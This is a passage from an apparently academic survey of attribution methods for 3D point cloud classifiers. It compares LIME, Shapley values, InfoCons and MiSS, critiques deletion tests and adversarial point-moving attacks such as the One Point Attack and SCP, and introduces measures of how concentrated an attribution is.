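Tan and Kotthaus also deleted the clusters with the most positive attributions and, separately, those with the most negative. If the attributions are right, the category score should fall in the first case and rise in the second. After subtracting the effect of random deletions, they correlated the two series of scores and reversed the sign, so that 1 is the best possible result. For the top 15% of points, LIME reached 0.62, Integrated Gradients 0.48 and plain gradients −0.57. The comparison somewhat favours LIME, because LIME and the test both work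 by deleting points. Tan and Kotthaus also chose 128 clusters because that setting had performed best in their quantitative tests.

LIME can help explain mistakes. When PointNet misclassified flower pots as plants, the positive attributions lay mainly on the plant above the pot. Tan and Kotthaus consider both labels reasonable, so the error is partly due to the dataset.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the gains of a joint effort among the players. For a point cloud, the players are regions and v(S) is the classifier's score when only the regions in the set S are present. The Shapley value of region i is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the regions to an empty cloud:

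φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and n is the number of regions. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. The chair has six possible orders:

| Order of adding | Legs add | Back adds | Seat adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs, back, seat | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Legs, seat, back | 4 | 2 | 2 |
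| Back, legs, seat | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Back, seat, legs | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Seat, legs, back | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Seat, back, legs | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The values add up to 8, the difference between the scores of the complete chair and the empty cloud. No other rule has this property and also gives equal values to interchangeable regions, zero to a region that never changes the score, and, when two scoring functions are added, the sum of each region's values under the two functions.

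Shen, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing*, divided each cloud into 32 regions by farthest point sampling. They scored the classifier's output as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct category. This score keeps rising even when p is close to 1. They estimated each region's Shapley value by sampling, since an exact calculation would need billions of runs of the classifier. *Adaptive Local Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Clouds for Augmented Reality* (2023) uses the same values to choose which regions to attack.

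KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear fit, like LIME but with different weights. It scored only −0.21 in Tan and Kotthaus's deletion test. They blame its weights, which give great influence to clouds with only a few clusters left, where the object's shape has largely disappeared.

### What counts as an absent point

One can hide part of an image by painting over it in a neutral colour. A point cloud has no background colour, but deleting points seems the natural substitute because empty space contains no points. Tan and Kotthaus chose deletion for LIME. They argue that overwriting the points' coordinates instead can leave a dense cluster that may itself change the score.

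Deletion fails on some networks when too few points remain. The version of PointNet++ that Shen and colleagues used requires more than 512 points, and their version of DGCNN more than 20. Computing Shapley values requires the score of each region on its own, and a region contains only 32 points on average. Instead of deleting points, Shen and colleagues therefore moved them to the centre of the cloud, as Zheng and colleagues had done for their saliency score.

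If all the regions are absent, every point lies at the centre. A network that Shen and colleagues trained on adversarial rotations and shifts classified this supposedly empty cloud as a knife with high confidence. The attributions for a real knife would then add up to very little, as they would for a real guitar with PointNet, which classifies points at the origin as a guitar.

Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025), in *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation*, point out another problem with moving points to the centre. If only the legs of a chair remain, the centre lies in the gap between them, so the moved points act as an extra part. Mulawade et al. instead move the absent points onto a random point of the remaining structure. In one test, they moved an airplane's wing points once to the tail and once to the fuselage, and all 16 category scores were the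 same in both cases.

Mulawade and colleagues tested their method on a PointNet, where copies of an existing point have no effect, so moving points onto an existing one is equivalent to deleting them. With mean pooling, hundreds of copies of a point on an object's tail would pull the average towards the tail. In DGCNN, all 20 nearest neighbours of that point could be copies of it. The method is presented as suitable for any classifier, but the test does not show that the moved points have no effect in other networks.

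### Parts that people can name

K-means groups points by distance, so a cluster on a chair can combine half a leg with a corner of the seat. In one of Mulawade and colleagues' examples, the top of a chair was the most important of three clusters. With up to twelve clusters, the highest scores moved to a corner of the seat and the bottom of a leg.

Mulawade and colleagues therefore use networks trained to label parts, such as wings and engines. They have one for each of 16 categories and select it according to the classifier's answer. Each part gets two scores:

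absence score = |P(cloud) − P(cloud without the part)|

presence score = −|P(cloud) − P(part alone)|

where P is the output for the predicted category. In the chair example, the absence scores are 5 for the legs, 2 for the back and 0 for the seat, and the presence scores are −4, −6 and −8. The absolute value hides the direction of the effect, so a part that counts against the category can look as important as one that supports it.

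A part's absence score depends on the rest of the object. Among eight airplanes, the wings had the highest score in the four with two engines, while the fuselage had the highest score in the four with four engines. Mulawade and colleagues explain that when a four-engine airplane loses its wings, the two engines on each side still suggest where the wings had been. A low absence score can therefore mean that other parts carry the same information.

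The part labels were 65% to 80% accurate, and a misclassified object is sent to the wrong labelling network. The only evidence for the method is individual examples, and its faithfulness was not tested across a dataset. Familiar part names make the explanations easy to discuss, but the network may rely on only half of a named part.

### InfoCons

InfoCons, from Li and colleagues, scores individual points but is meant to pick out coherent structures. It is based on the information bottleneck, the idea of keeping only as much of an input as one needs to predict the answer. For a cloud x, a selected set C and the classifier's answer y, the objective is

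maximise I(C; y) − β I(x; C)

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours sets that predict the answer. The second term penalises sets that keep more of the cloud than necessary, such as those with many similar points from one flat surface. β sets the strength of this penalty.

Li and colleagues approximate this objective by training a small attention network, while the classifier stays fixed. The attention network takes the features z from an intermediate layer and gives each one a mask value m between 0 and 1. The classifier then continues with

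ẑ = m z + (1 − m) ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the features. If z = 2, ε = 0.4 and m = 0.75, the classifier receives 1.6. Training keeps the classification accurate while pushing the features towards noise, so high mask values should survive only where the prediction needs them. A point's score is the average of its mask values.

This method treats a point as absent by using noise to remove its distinctive features, while keeping the point in place. The noise matters in networks where a point's features also describe its neighbours, such as PointNet++. A version without noise worked on PointNet but gave high scores to nearly all points in these networks.

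Li and colleagues look for coherent parts because people can use them to understand an error. For example, when DGCNN misclassified one object as a flower pot, the highest scores lay on the pot. But the objective has no term for the distance between selected points or for human judgement, so any coherence is a by-product, which they assessed from pictures. In some of their PCT examples, no tested value of β produced a recognisable part.

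The evidence that Zheng and colleagues' gradient score picks out clusters at corners comes from pictures marking the 200 highest-scoring points in each of four networks. The networks' designs include simple layers, neighbourhoods processed in stages, and attention. The points selected by InfoCons varied more from network to network. The gradient score's smaller variation does not prove it wrong, since networks trained on the same objects may rely on the same places. Huang and colleagues' sensitivity score, which has no built-in preference for outer points, also gave considerably overlapping results across networks.

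Li and colleagues also used InfoCons scores to guide the Shape-Invariant attack on DGCNN. The success rate rose only from 99.76% to 99.80%, and the Chamfer distance fell by about 2%.

### The smallest sufficient set

Xing and Lagniez (2026), in *MiSS*, look for a smallest set of regions that is enough to preserve the prediction. They call a set C sufficient if the classifier f keeps its answer y with high probability when random material replaces all the other regions:

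Pr[ f(cloud with only C kept) = y ] ≥ τ

They set τ to 0.85. The set is minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient.

Suppose the network predicts "chair" whenever the score is at least 5. The legs and back are then sufficient, as are the legs and seat, but no single region is, so the search can correctly return either pair. If it returns the legs and seat, each gets an attribution of 1 and the back gets 0, although the back's Shapley value is five times the seat's.

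To replace a region, MiSS takes a patch of surface from another object and fits it to the region's position, size and number of points. Xing and Lagniez chose this because deletion and zeroed coordinates can produce clouds unlike anything in the training data. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the cloud into 16 regions for ModelNet40 or 40 for ShapeNet, using position and curvature, and test each region alone.
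2. Use a MaxSAT solver to propose a set. This kind of program satisfies a list of strict rules and as many weighted preferences as possible. The rules exclude sets that have already failed, and the preferences favour small sets and regions that did well in earlier tests.
3. Keep the proposed regions, replace the others at random and run the classifier on up to 500 such clouds. Stop early if the success rate is clearly above or below 85%.
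4. After a success, search only for smaller sets. After a failure, exclude the set and all its subsets. Return to step 2.

If no candidates remain, the search certifies the last successful set as the smallest. The proof assumes that adding an original region to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. This may be false for real classifiers, since LIME finds clusters that count against the predicted category. Individual tests can also be wrong, because the standard error is still about 1.6 percentage points after 500 runs, so a set with a true success rate of 84% could pass. If the search reaches its 60-second time limit, the last successful set has still passed its test, but a smaller one may exist.

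There are 14,892 possible sets of at most six of the 16 regions. On ModelNet40, a MiSS search took an average of 20 seconds for PointNet and 39 for PointMLP. Stopping at the first sufficient set reduced this to 10 and 23 seconds, with almost the same precision, meaning how often the prediction stays the same under the random replacements. For PointMLP, MiSS had a precision of 87.0%, compared with 65.8% for the best of four rule-based methods. On ShapeNet, the figures were 95.0% and 94.8%. The comparison favours MiSS because its search selects sets by their precision.

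The ShapeNet results also cast doubt on the patches. Xing and Lagniez report coverage, the share of randomly drawn sets of regions that contain the explanation. Their settings suggest that each region has a 50% chance of being in a random set, so coverage would be about 50% for a one-region explanation and 25% for a two-region one. The averages were 45% and 46%, which implies that most explanations consisted of a single region out of 40. One fortieth of an object is unlikely to determine its category. It is more plausible that the patches preserve the object's rough outline, because they are in the same places as the regions they replace.

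### Access, cost and unit

| Method | What it needs from the classifier | Runs per object | Unit | Treatment of absent points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Category score | 1,000 | 128 clusters | Deletion |
| Shapley values | Category probability | About 31 per sampled order | 32 regions | Move to the centre |
| Named parts | Category score | One per part, plus one | Usually 2 to 6 parts | Move onto a remaining point |
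| InfoCons | Internal features and gradients | 1 after training | Single points | Noise in place of features |
| MiSS | Predicted category | Up to 500 per candidate set | 16 or 40 regions | Patches from other objects |

More runs can improve the ranking of points. When Li and colleagues deleted 500 points using LIME's ranking, DGCNN's accuracy fell to 68.0% with 100 runs per object and to 45.2% with 1,000 runs, which took 4.5 seconds. With InfoCons's ranking, it fell to 73.5% after one run of 0.01 seconds, but the method's attention network first needed about an hour of training.

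Whether scores are given to points or regions also affects how spread out an attribution looks. Suppose six points have scores of 6, −6, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and each region's score is the sum of its points' scores. The first two points hold 60% of the total absolute score. If they share a region and the other four form two more pairs, the region scores are 0, 4 and 4. The two strongest scores cancel, and the attribution looks evenly split between the other two regions. If each strong point shares a region with a weak one, the region scores are 8, −4 and 4, and one region holds half of the absolute total.

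Tan and Kotthaus describe this cancellation in LIME maps with 20, 64 and 128 clusters. Using 1,024 clusters, one per point, avoids the cancellation. However, 1,000 altered clouds are too few to determine 1,024 coefficients, and the map no longer agreed with the others.

Large regions also limit how concentrated a map can be. If a cloud of 1,024 points is divided into 16 equal regions and each point takes its region's score, an attribution confined to one region still covers 64 points. MiSS gives every selected region the same score, so three selected regions always cover about 19% of the cloud. The scores also depend on how the cloud is divided into parts. Mulawade and colleagues found that a motorbike's wheels had a high score as one part, but when they scored the wheels separately, the front wheel mattered more than the rear.

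InfoCons does not use regions, but the spread of its scores depends partly on the parameter β. Li and colleagues treated high variance in the scores as a sign of a good map and considered it when choosing β. A concentrated InfoCons map may therefore reflect the choice of β as much as the classifier's reliance on a few points.

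## Changing the points that an attribution ranks highest

If an attribution is faithful, changing the points it ranks highest should affect the prediction more than changing the same number of other points. Researchers check this by deleting the top-ranked points or by moving them. Deletion leaves holes in the object, which may make it unlike anything in the training data. Moving a point keeps the number of points the same, but can create misleading evidence at the new position.

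### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve starts with the complete cloud. The tester removes points from the highest rank to the lowest and records the category's score, or the accuracy over many objects, after each step. An insertion curve starts with an empty cloud and adds the points in the same order. With a good ranking, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early. The usual summary is the area under each curve. If s₀, s₁, …, sₙ are the scores after n equal steps,

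area = (1/n) Σ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ) / 2

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n. For the three-part chair from the Shapley example, whose parts rank in the order legs, back, seat, the curves are:

| Steps taken | Score during deletion | Score during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |

The area is 2.33 for deletion and 5.33 for insertion. With the opposite ranking (seat, back, legs), it is 5.33 for deletion and 2.33 for insertion, because adding the top k parts to an empty cloud gives the same object as deleting all the others. An insertion curve is therefore a deletion curve that starts with the lowest-ranked points, read from right to left. Zheng and colleagues' dropping experiment in effect covered both insertion and deletion, since they deleted the highest-scoring points in one test and the lowest-scoring points in another.

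Both curves depend only on the order of the points. An attribution that gives the legs 7.9, the back 0.08 and the seat 0.02 has the same curves as one that gives them 3, 2.7 and 2.3. A deletion test can therefore support a ranking, but it cannot show whether the attribution is as concentrated as it looks.

### Unfamiliar clouds

The main weakness of these tests is that the altered cloud may be unlike any training input. A drop in accuracy may mean that the deleted points were evidence for the category, or only that the network classifies objects with holes poorly. Insertion tests have the same problem at the start, when the clouds consist of a few dozen points from one or two places.

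How a hole affects the network depends on the architecture. In PointNet, deleting points may produce a combination of pooled features that the final layers never received in training. In PointNet++ or DGCNN, the points around the hole also get new neighbours, so the network receives evidence of an edge that the original object did not have.

Random deletion is the usual control, but it is only a partial one because it thins the cloud evenly and leaves the outline intact, while deleting the top-ranked points often removes a whole leg or wing. Removing clumps of the same size from random places would be a closer control. Retraining the network on clouds with holes would make such inputs familiar, but the test would then apply to a different network from the one the attribution was computed for.

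### How much of a ranking comes from the shape

*No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues, 2022) reports a deletion test with two controls. The researchers deleted 100 points from each ModelNet40 test object in three ways. The first used Zheng and colleagues' saliency score, recalculated after every ten deletions. The second used a score that they predicted from the object's shape, without access to the network under attack. The third chose points at random.

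| Network | Highest saliency | Highest score predicted from shape | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 39.98% | 21.80% | 13.82% |
| PointNet++ | 19.72% | 17.49% | 11.67% |
| DGCNN | 25.46% | 22.07% | 10.23% |
| PointConv | 22.01% | 18.09% | 11.01% |

Naderi and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they are evidently error rates over all test objects. PointConv's accuracy after saliency deletion was 77.99%, which is an error rate of exactly 22.01%. Its error rate on complete clouds was already 11.53%, so deleting 100 random points did no measurable harm. The random column is therefore a fair estimate of each network's error rate on complete clouds.

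To predict the scores, they calculated 14 features for each point, including the distance from the centre of the cloud, the number of points within a radius of 0.1, and the distance between the point and the weighted average of its neighbours, which tends to be large at edges and corners. They fitted a weighted sum of these features to the saliency scores. The fit explained about 94% of the variation among the top-ranked points, and the weights were similar for PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. The weighted sum was less successful at finding the top-ranked points in a complete cloud. Just over half of its top 200 were among the 200 points with the highest saliency, compared with about 20% for a random choice.

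After the random errors were subtracted, the shape score had 31% of the saliency score's effect on PointNet, 64% on PointConv, 72% on PointNet++ and 78% on DGCNN. At least outside PointNet, much of what the saliency ranking identifies is therefore common to many networks, namely tips, edges and thin parts whose removal changes the object. Part of this agreement arises because the saliency formula already includes the distance from the centre, one of the 14 features.

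The rest of the effect appears to depend on the network. When the weights came from PointNet's scores alone, deleting the points that the shape score ranked highest caused an error rate of 25.4% on PointNet, far below the 39.98% for PointNet's saliency score. On the other three networks, deletion by the shape score caused more errors (20.1% to 21.1%) than deletion by PointNet's saliency score (15.6% to 17.9%). A ranking that passes a deletion test may therefore have identified what makes the object recognisable in general, so it needs to beat a shape-based ranking before it counts as evidence about one network.

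### The One Point Attack

Tan and Kotthaus moved the top-ranked point instead of deleting it. Their One Point Attack uses Integrated Gradients (IG) to choose a single point. It then searches for a position of that point that changes the prediction:

1. Calculate the IG attribution for the predicted category and select the point with the highest value. The attack does this once, on the original cloud.
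2. Calculate the gradient of the objective and set it to zero for every other point.
3. Move the selected point with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each coordinate.
4. Compare the average score of the original category over the last 25 steps with the average over the previous 25. If it has risen, add random Gaussian noise to the point's position.
5. Stop as soon as another category has the highest score. Give up after a maximum number of steps, or when the score no longer responds to the noise.

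The attack minimises

L = α Z(P′) + β D(P, P′)

where Z is the raw score of the originally predicted category and D is the distance between the original cloud P and the changed cloud P′. α and β are weights. This differs from the Carlini-Wagner margin, which compares the correct category with its strongest rival. Here the attack pushes one score down until any other category overtakes it. In the main experiments β was 0, so distance cost nothing.

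At each step, the published pseudocode mistakenly takes the category scores from the original cloud, whose prediction cannot change. The text makes clear that the attack uses the scores of the changed cloud.

Adding the noise raised Tan and Kotthaus's success rate on PointNet from 56.1% to nearly 100%. They explain that the noise helps the search escape from positions where no small step improves the objective. Max-pooling makes such positions likely, because a point that no longer supplies any pooled maximum has a gradient of zero. A random jump can move the point to a place where it supplies one again.

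### The Critical Traversal Attack

Some objects may need more than one changed point, so the Critical Traversal Attack determines the number separately for each object. It starts with the highest-ranked point and runs the same optimisation without noise. Whenever the score stops falling or a round reaches its step limit, the attack adds the next point in the IG ranking and starts another round. The search can continue until it includes every point with a positive attribution, but an overall step limit usually ends it earlier. The pseudocode does not return the points to their original positions between rounds, so later rounds appear to build on earlier movements.

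The number of points that the attack changes is an upper limit on the smallest number needed, because the attack only tries sets from the top of one ranking. Changing the first and tenth points might succeed where changing the top three fails.

Tan and Kotthaus drew 25 test objects from each ModelNet40 category and attacked those that the network classified correctly. They counted an attack as successful if the network then assigned the object to any wrong category.

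| Network | One point: success | One point: Hausdorff distance | Traversal: success | Traversal: points moved | Traversal: Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.7% | 0.845 or 0.864 | 100% | 2 or 6 | 0.819 |
| PointNet++ | 99.1% | 16.1 | 99.5% | 6 | 8.90 |
| DGCNN | 90.9% | 1.69 | 100% | 3 | 1.48 |
| PointMLP | 52.9% | 1.90 | 99.8% | 13 | 0.983 |

Two of the PointNet entries have two values because the published results disagree. For the one-point case, some tables give a Hausdorff distance of 0.845 and a Chamfer distance of 0.000864, while others give 0.864 and 0.000845. The first pair is more plausible. When one of 1,024 points moves, 1,024 times the Chamfer distance equals the Hausdorff distance plus the gap between the point's old position and its nearest neighbour. The first pair implies a gap of 0.04, which is realistic for 1,024 points on an object of this size,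 whereas the second implies a gap of only 0.001.

The number of points moved in the traversal attack is less clear, because the tables give both 2 and 6 for the same setting, with identical success rates and distances. The 6 also appears for a version with a distance penalty, so someone may have copied it into the wrong row. However, Tan and Kotthaus write that a small penalty greatly reduced the average to 3.04, which would not be a reduction if the average without a penalty was 2. In either case, most of the movement comes from one point. The Chamfer distance implies a total of about 0.91, counted in both directions, and the point that moved farthest accounts for 0.82 of this.

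Changing a single point is much less likely to succeed when the attack must produce a particular wrong category chosen in advance. On PointNet, one point was enough in 58.5% of cases when the target was the category with the second-highest score, 20.9% when it was a random category, and 6.3% when it was the category with the lowest score. The traversal attack succeeded in at least 97.7% of cases for all three kinds of target, changing 5 to 13 points on average.

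### How far the point travels

ModelNet40 coordinates run from −1 to 1, so the Hausdorff distances in the table are very large. On PointNet, the point ends up an average of 0.845 from the nearest original point, which is nearly the radius of the whole object. On PointNet++, the average is 16.1, about eight times the coordinate range, although a few extreme cases could account for much of it.

Tan and Kotthaus consider the PointNet distance acceptable. They divide it equally among the three axes, which gives 0.488 per axis, or 24.4% of the range, and compare this to a change of 62 grey levels in an image. Unlike a grey level, however, a point can leave its range. They found that the changed clouds stayed within the original limits of −1 and 1 in 41.2% of cases for PointNet, 13.3% for PointNet++, 13.4% for DGCNN and 8.8% for PointMLP. Even a point inside these limits may lie far from the surface.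 An attack that enforced the limits during the search might do better than these percentages suggest, since the published attack did not require points to stay inside them.

Their experiment with images of handwritten digits gives an idea of how much this freedom matters. They changed one pixel at a time and fooled the classifier in 1.2% of cases. When they let the pixel take any numerical value, including values with no physical meaning, the rate rose to 51.7%.

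A single point can strongly influence PointNet if it is far from the object. PointNet computes each point's features with weighted sums and ReLUs, so as a point moves away in a straight line, each feature eventually either stays constant or changes linearly with distance. A feature that grows by 1.5 per unit of distance is 15 higher after 10 units, and it then determines its entry in the pooled vector regardless of the other 1,023 points.

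Tan and Kotthaus saw this behaviour before they designed the attack, when they tried to produce a typical example of a category by changing a cloud to maximise the category's score. After 1,000 steps, the result did not resemble a typical object. A few points had moved far outwards, and IG gave these points nearly all of the positive attribution.

A lone point far from the object is also easy to detect. In the preprint, Tan and Kotthaus concede that defences such as outlier removal "easily filtered" their attacks. A simple filter detected 98.6% of the one-point examples and always identified the right point. For the traversal attack, it detected 99.2% of the examples but only 45.6% of the moved points, which fits the impression that the additional points hardly move.

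The success rates for PointNet++ and PointMLP also depend on chance, because both networks choose centres by farthest point sampling, which starts at a random point. When Tan and Kotthaus classified the same adversarial clouds again with different random starts, only 9.4% still fooled PointNet++ and 17.8% still fooled PointMLP. They suggest that the attacked point drops out of the sample and a neighbour takes its place. This explanation is more plausible for small displacements than for large ones, because farthest point sampling always selects a point that lies far from all the others. The 99.1% success rate for PointNet++ therefore holds for one particular run of the network.

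### Attack success as a test of attribution

Tan and Kotthaus propose the one-point attack as a way to compare attribution methods. They reason that a more accurate attribution should select a more influential point, so the attack should succeed more often. They ran the attack on PointNet with points selected by three attribution methods and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

| Method that selects the point | Success rate | Hausdorff distance |
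|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 82.5% | 0.801 |
| Guided backpropagation | 83.4% | 0.802 |
| Integrated Gradients | 98.7% | 0.845 |

The result shows that this attack works better when it starts from the point with the highest IG value than from the point with the highest gradient. This is useful to an attacker and agrees with the comparisons in earlier sections, where IG also did better than plain gradients. The result is weaker as evidence that IG is faithful, for several reasons.

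There is no result for changing a randomly chosen point. If that succeeded 80% of the time, plain gradients would have contributed almost nothing, whereas a rate of 10% would make all three methods look impressive. A high rate is conceivable because the noise can move a point to a position from which the search can continue.

The test also measures a point's effect at its new position, whereas an attribution is supposed to describe its contribution at the original one. A move both removes a point and adds one, and the addition may cause most of the change in the classifier's output. The wrong answers suggest that it does, because the most common one was "radio" and the classifier labelled nearly all attacked doors as curtains. The far-away point therefore seems to supply evidence for particular categories. Deleting the selected point and measuring how far the score falls could separate the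 two effects.

Part of IG's lead may also come from the usual baseline at the origin, which favours outer points. These points may be easier to push out of the object, regardless of how much the network relied on them. Finally, the test uses only the top-ranked point in each object, so an attribution method could do well even if it ranked the other 1,023 at random.

### Moving several points by small amounts

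An attacker who may change a few dozen points does not have to move any of them far. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, let the optimisation choose the points. Each point i has a displacement eᵢ and a switch aᵢ between 0 and 1, and its new position is pᵢ + aᵢeᵢ. The attack minimises

λ₁ Σ aᵢ + λ₂ D(P, P′) + h(P′)

where h is a Carlini-Wagner margin, cut off at zero once the attack succeeds. The first term charges for every point in use. The switches start at random at 0.0001 or 0.9999, and 250 gradient steps adjust them together with the displacements. At the end, a point stays in place if its switch is exactly 0.

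Kim and colleagues compared this with fixed rules for choosing points, which they took from earlier deletion attacks. They shifted the chosen points instead of removing them. The table gives their results for PointNet on ModelNet40.

| Choice of points | Success rate | Points moved | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.6% | 413 | 0.0025 |
| Highest saliency | 58.4% | 424 | 0.0025 |
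| Lowest saliency | 56.0% | 358 | 0.0025 |
| Most pooled maxima | 63.2% | 303 | 0.0025 |
| Critical points, removed in turn | 19.0% | 50 | 0.0094 |
| Optimised switches | 89.4% | 36 | 0.0188 |

The optimised attack moved far fewer points but moved them up to seven times as far as most of the other attacks did, so the success rates do not reflect the choice of points alone. The first three rows are easier to compare because they have the same Hausdorff distance. Moving the most salient, least salient or random points gave almost the same success rate, although the same kind of score had separated points sharply in Zheng and colleagues' deletion experiment. A ranking can evidently predict the effect of removing points and still be nearly useless for choosing which ones to shift slightly.

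Kim and colleagues also tested whether their attack finds PointNet's critical points. About half of the points it selected were critical, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. They take this as a sign that the attack reaches the vulnerable part of the cloud, but they don't compare these figures with chance. The step sizes in Liu and colleagues' gradient attack suggest that roughly 576 of the 1,024 points are critical. If so, about 56% of randomly selected points would be critical.

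In a more direct experiment on scanned objects from ScanObjectNN, the attack started with only the critical points' switches on. It used 29 points, compared with 37 after a random start, but succeeded no more often (88.0% of objects, compared with 90.2%).

The required number of points also varies between networks. The same method needed 59 points for a success rate of 88.8% on PointNet++, and 107 points for 62.2% on DGCNN, the most resistant of the five networks tested.

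### Points in a few tiny regions

In *RDPA* (IJCAI 2025), Shi, Chen and colleagues choose 36 points by shape alone. They argue that changing points scattered along the outline does little damage to the structure, while changing points from one region deforms it too visibly, so they aim for several small groups.

For each point, the method takes the 30 nearest neighbours and calculates how much their positions vary in three perpendicular directions. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ are these variances, the score is

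s = λ₁² · [ (λ₁ − λ₂)² + (λ₁ − λ₃)² + (λ₂ − λ₃)² ] / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + 1)

The fraction is meant to measure how unequal the three directions are. However, the objects have a radius of 1, so the variances among 30 neighbours are usually far below 1, and the constant 1 makes up most of the denominator. The score therefore depends mainly on the size of the neighbourhood. If all distances within it double, the variances grow fourfold and the score about 256-fold. Thirty points on a thin leg span a greater length than thirty points on a broad seat, which helps to explain why the selected points gather in a few places.

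A trained network then moves the 36 points in a single pass. The attack fooled PointNet on 93.5% of ModelNet40 objects, with a Hausdorff distance of 0.095. When Shi and colleagues replaced their selection with Zheng and colleagues' saliency map, the success rate was still 90.3%. The gain of about three percentage points shows that good points can be chosen without gradients, but also that the choice makes little difference here.

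The results for different neighbourhood sizes support the same conclusion. The success rate was 90.7% with 5 neighbours and 92.2% with all 1,024 points as neighbours. When all points are neighbours, every point has the same neighbourhood and should receive the same score under the formula, so the choice of 36 points is essentially arbitrary. Because the attack does almost as well with arbitrary points, its success is weak evidence of which points the classifier relied on.

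### Points that work together

All of these rankings score points one at a time. Sparse and cooperative perturbation (SCP), which Tang, Hao and colleagues introduced in *Less Is More* (December 2025), instead searches for a set of points that has a strong effect when they move together. They argue that networks combine features from neighbouring points, so two changes can reinforce each other in ways that individual scores don't show.

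SCP does not abandon individual scores entirely. It begins with the 256 points that have the largest gradients and builds a smaller set from them, one point at a time. To decide whether a point fits, it uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope of the loss changes as the points move. If A is the block for the points already in the set, C the block for the new point and B the block that links them, SCP accepts the new point when every eigenvalue of

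C − Bᵀ A⁻¹ B

is positive, with a tolerance of 0.000001. This keeps the loss convex, or bowl-shaped, for small joint movements of the set. The attack then optimises the positions of the selected points, with ten rounds of search for the distance penalty and 500 steps per round.

The success rate was 100% for all four networks tested. The table lists the PointNet result alongside those of the other attacks in this section.

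| Attack on PointNet | Points moved | Success rate | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Point Attack | 1 | 98.7% | 0.845 |
| Kim and colleagues | 36 | 89.4% | 0.0188 |
| RDPA | 36 | 93.5% | 0.0953 |
| SCP | 34 | 100% | 0.0032 |

SCP moved about as many points as Kim and colleagues' attack, but only about a sixth as far. On DGCNN, SCP moved 62 points, while theirs moved 138 and succeeded on 73.6% of objects in the same comparison. The choice of points may explain these gains, but SCP also had up to 5,000 gradient steps per object, compared with 250 in Kim and colleagues' original settings.

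The mathematical argument for cooperation has a gap. Tang and colleagues call a set of movements cooperative if the loss for a weighted mixture of them is higher than the weighted average of their separate losses, and say that convexity guarantees this. Convexity actually guarantees that the mixture's loss is no higher than that average. The inequality probably has the wrong sign, since the attack minimises this loss.

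Even with the sign corrected, convexity does not require the points to interact. Suppose the attacker's loss is (2 − u)² + (2 − v)², where u and v are the distances that points A and B move. Moving only A or only B by 2 gives a loss of 4. Moving each by 1 gives a loss of 2, which is below the average of 4. The set therefore meets the corrected definition, although the loss is a sum of separate terms for A and B, so neither point affects the other's contribution.

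The acceptance rule works against interaction between points, because a stronger link can only lower the test value. Take a simplified case with one coordinate per point, where A = 4 and C = 3. With no link between the points (B = 0), the test value is 3. With B = 2 it falls to 3 − 4/4 = 2, and with B = 4 it falls to 3 − 16/4 = −1, so SCP rejects the point. SCP's success shows that a small set of jointly optimised points can fool these networks, but its selection rule favours points that curve the loss strongly on their own. Showing that the chosen points reinforce each other would require a direct test, such as comparing the effect of moving them all with the sum of their separate effects.

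## Measuring how concentrated an attribution is

Deletion tests use only the order of the points, whereas concentration depends on the sizes of their attributions. Most measures start by converting each point's attribution aᵢ into its share of the total,

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ |aⱼ|

so that no share is negative and all of them add up to 1. A point that counts against the predicted category gets the same share as one that supports it equally strongly.

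### Counting the largest and the positive points

The simplest measure is the top-k share, the sum of the k largest shares. It ranges from k/n, when all n points have equal attributions, to 1, when k or fewer points have all the attribution. The top ten points have at least about 1% of the attribution in a cloud of 1,024 points and at least about 4% in a cloud of 256, so comparing clouds of different sizes requires setting k to a fixed percentage of the points. The top-k share also does not depend on how the attribution is divided within the top k or among the remaining points.

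Tan and Kotthaus report a related figure, the percentage of points in the "top 20%" of the attribution. This could mean the highest-ranked points that together hold 20% of the total attribution, or the points that score within 20% of the maximum, and the two readings can give very different percentages.

They also count the points with a positive attribution, which ranges from 0 to n. This is the only measure here that uses the sign, and it ignores size, so a point with an attribution of 0.000001 counts as much as a point with 1. If the attributions of most points were random noise around zero, about half of those points would count as positive. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, raise the same objection to measuring sparsity by counting zeros, which they consider completely inappropriate for noisy data.

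### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, compares every point with every other. Tan and Kotthaus apply it to absolute attributions:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ | |aᵢ| − |aⱼ| | / (2n² ā)

Both sums run over all n points, and ā is the mean absolute attribution. With the shares sorted from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest, p₍ₙ₎, a shorter formula gives the same value:

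G = Σ (2k − n − 1) p₍ₖ₎ / n

The result is 0 when all points have equal attributions. When one of the n points has all the attribution, the result is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four points and 0.999 for 1,024.

The Lorenz curve plots the share of the attribution held by the lowest-ranked 10% of points, the lowest 20%, and so on up to 100%. The curve is a straight diagonal line if all attributions are equal, and sags below that line if they are not. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

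### Entropy and focus

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are distributed:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

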